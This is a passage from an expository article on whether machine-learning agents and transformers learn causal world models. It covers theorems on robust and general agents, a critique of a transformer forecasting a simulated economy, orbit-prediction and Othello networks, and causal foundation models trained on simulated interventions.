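The observer now tells the agent about a random intervention. With probability q, someone sets X to 0 and leaves Y alone. Otherwise, someone forces Y to be 0. Y is then 1 with probability q × p, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q × p passes one half. This gives

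p = 1 / (2 × the value of q at which the guess switches)

If the guess switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8. The observer then repeats the procedure with X set to 1. If the guess now switches at q = 0.83, then p is 0.6, so X influences Y. If Y influenced X instead, setting X would not change Y, and the guess would switch at the same q both times.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer could only narrow p to between 0.76 and 0.84. A weak causal link could easily go undetected within that range. The full proof extends this method to larger graphs, working back from the variables that directly affect the score. It fails only in finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average.

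Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for any of these interventions and for other ways of scoring the agent.

This is an argument for causal knowledge, but not for restricting a model to causal inputs. In the earlier break-even example, X2 was an effect of Y, and a new laboratory's readings of X2 were all too high by d. An agent that knew this could subtract d and keep using X2, though it would need to know how X2 relates to Y.

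### Why ordinary training may not produce one

The theorem makes strong demands of the agent. It must cope with interventions on every variable that matters to its score, including those it can't observe. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which suits a diagnosis but not a treatment or an interest rate. (A follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do.)

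Even a proof without these limits would not show that training produces robust agents. Without further assumptions, data on X and Y from a single environment fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well, but the two explanations predict different results when someone changes X. No training method can tell which is right from such data alone. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions involves a hidden causal discovery problem. They acknowledge that rewarding an agent for robustness encourages it to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it can.

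As in the earlier wage example, more data from the same conditions would not help a model learn the structure. Data from several environments or inputs from the new conditions might. For example, if Y becomes more common and the distribution of X also changes, that is evidence that Y influences X.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that face new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability. A goal can consist of up to n steps in sequence, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at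 most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent that succeeds 90 percent as often as the best agent, the limit is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a good deal about what its actions do. The proof again uses forced choices. The agent faces two incompatible goals, and its first action indicates which one is more achievable.

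However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises only for the immediate result of an action, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

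This world model predicts the consequences of actions, but it may not contain all the causal links needed after a shift. If two variables, X and Y, describe the same moment, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which influences the other. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this as long as the environment stays the same, but it needs to know if someone intervenes on X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Success on many tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will hold up when the mechanisms change.

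### A transformer in a simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas tested whether a network could learn enough from economic data to make predictions under a new policy. They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a simple relative of the DSGE models described earlier. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to forecast the output gap, inflation and the interest rate, and tested it on parameter settings that were not in its training data.

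The transformer's forecasts followed the simulated economy closely over 50 periods, including most turning points, although they slightly underestimated the largest movements. The transformer was worse at tracing the effect of a single shock over time. It generally got the initial direction right and was close to the right size in the long run, but in between its predictions oscillated, overshot and sometimes changed sign. Linear regressions on past values had about ten times the transformer's mean squared error and greatly overestimated the immediate effects of shocks.

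However, Gupta and Imas later added a note acknowledging that the transformer had received the parameters of the new regime and the shocks themselves. The regressions had to forecast without knowing the shocks, so the comparison is not a fair one. Consider an economy with one variable:

y = 0.9 × previous y + shock

Suppose the shocks have a variance of 1. A regression that has learned the coefficient of 0.9 perfectly still has a mean squared error of 1, because it can't predict the next shock. A network that is given the shock as an input but wrongly uses a coefficient of 0.76 has an error of only about 0.1, a tenth of the regression's, even though its model of the economy is less accurate.

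The same example shows how a model can forecast well but mispredict the effects of a shock. An error in the coefficient has little effect over one period but compounds over several. After eight periods, 43 percent of a shock remains in the true economy, while the network predicts 11 percent.

The first version shows that the network learned how parameters and shocks translate into outcomes, since it could apply this to new settings. But an economist who wants to forecast under a new policy doesn't know next quarter's shocks, and rarely knows the economy's parameters.

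In a second version, Gupta and Imas gave the transformer only the observed variables and compared it with a *Kalman filter*, which estimates a system's hidden state by combining a forecast from a set of equations with each new observation. They report that the transformer had a substantially lower error.

That result depends on the filter's parameters, which the paper doesn't specify. If an economy is linear and its shocks follow normal distributions, a Kalman filter with the true parameters has the lowest mean squared error that any method can achieve with the same data. A transformer could match it but not beat it, except by luck in a finite sample. So if the simulated economy met these conditions, the filter must have had the wrong parameters.

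One possibility is that the same filter was used in every regime. Suppose the coefficient in the one-variable economy is 0.9 in some regimes and 0.3 in others, and the filter always uses 0.6. Its mean squared error is about 1.47 when the coefficient is 0.9 and 1.10 when it is 0.3, whereas a forecaster who knew the regime would have an error of 1. A transformer might get close to 1 by working out the regime from recent data. That would be useful, but a fair test would compare the transformer with a filter re-estimated for each regime, and would also report the error with the true parameters as a lower limit.

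All the network's training data came from one set of human-written equations run under different settings, so even if it won a fair comparison, that would not mean it had discovered the structure of an economy from ordinary data. Gupta and Imas accept that the result may not extend to other economic models or to a complete change of regime.

*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a transformer on a mix of real macroeconomic data and millions of artificial histories drawn from a DSGE model, because real data is scarce. This resembles the earlier method of using theory as a prior, and it has the same weakness when a policy has not been tried before.

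### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also forecast accurately without learning the mechanism at all. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not seen.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and the distance. The predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

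A transformer trained on the board game Othello had a similar problem. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that has learned the game should treat them alike when it learns a new task about the board. The transformer did so in about 70 percent of cases, no more often than a network with no training on the game. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. It tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which it didn't need to tell apart to predict which moves are legal.

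Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier found a representation of the board inside an Othello network, and changing that representation altered the network's predicted moves. The two findings are compatible, because a network may represent the board for one task without relying on it when it learns another.

All of this is consistent with the theorem about robust agents, because the orbit network only had to predict the motion of undisturbed planets. That task didn't require predicting what would happen if something changed their motion.

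*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors did not build up. The network then learned the size and shape of each planet's ellipse, but it still did not represent the forces precisely.

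That took one more change, which was to let the network see only the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next. When the network was given only two, a linear function of its internal values recovered the forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² for the forces was about 0.9, but the measurements of the ellipse could be recovered nearly perfectly.

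The restriction is a mild form of human-specified structure. It limits which past information the network can use, but doesn't build in the law of gravity. It also made long-range forecasts less accurate than those of the network that used 100 positions.

The force-based network should have the advantage after an intervention. If a collision changed a planet's velocity, the old ellipse would no longer apply, but the network could start predicting again from two positions recorded after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that this kind of robustness requires learning the mechanism, but they did not measure the gain.

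### Networks trained on simulated causes

The tabular foundation models described earlier learn from artificial causal systems, but they predict what happens when nobody intervenes. *Causal foundation models* train on similar data to predict the effects of interventions. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random structural causal model, including a treatment and an outcome.
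2. Generate a table of data from it without any intervention.
3. Replace the treatment's equation with a fixed value and calculate the new outcomes.
4. Train the network to predict those outcomes from the table alone.

After many rounds, the network can estimate a treatment's effect from a new table without further training. The user doesn't have to supply a causal graph, but the developer has already chosen which causal systems to simulate.

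No amount of such training can determine which causal account is right when the data fit several. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two variables, T and Y, where Y equals 0.25 × T plus noise. Either variable could be the cause given the data, so a network trained on all kinds of causal systems gives equal weight to both possibilities. Setting T to 2 should raise the average of Y to 0.5 if T is the cause and leave it at 0 otherwise. The network's average prediction is 0.25, half the true effect. Telling the network that T causes Y is enough to correct this.

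Developers deal with the ambiguity in different ways. Do-PFN is trained on systems in which the data may not determine the effect, so that its estimates can show more uncertainty in such cases. CausalPFN is trained only on systems where the recorded variables account for everything that affects both who receives the treatment and how they respond. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma and Frauen (2025) train separate networks for different sets of assumptions, so the user has to know which set applies. In tests where CausalPFN's narrower assumption is true, it outperforms Do-PFN, which Stith and colleagues attribute partly to that assumption.

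Causal foundation models reportedly perform as well as or better than leading methods fitted separately to each dataset. The benchmark uses records from LaLonde's job-training study, but with simulated outcomes that depend only on the recorded characteristics and the treatment. The true effects are therefore known, and no hidden factor can distort the comparison, whereas nobody can test whether real data meet that second condition.

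Reuter and colleagues let users add what they know about causes to a general-purpose network. For each pair of variables, the user can state that one influences the other, state that it doesn't, or leave the question open. The influence may be indirect, so a user can enter that smoking causes cancer without knowing the biological steps. Dates can rule out some influences, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. With this information, the general network matched networks trained for specific causal structures, and even partial information improved its estimates substantially. However, the method assumes that no relevant variable is missing.

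These tests measure how well a network estimates treatment effects, not whether it stays accurate when conditions change. Some researchers have begun to simulate such changes. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which trains on causal systems that change over time. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) generates time series with both interventions and sudden regime changes, which is closer to what economists need, but it reports only preliminary experiments so far.

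The most direct comparison between learning causal structure from data and being given it is in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), which trained networks with and without the correct causal graph on matched data from simulations of several agents acting together. When the networks could observe everything, the graph made no difference to their errors in new conditions. The graph helped when they could observe only part of the environment, and when the layout of the environment changed.
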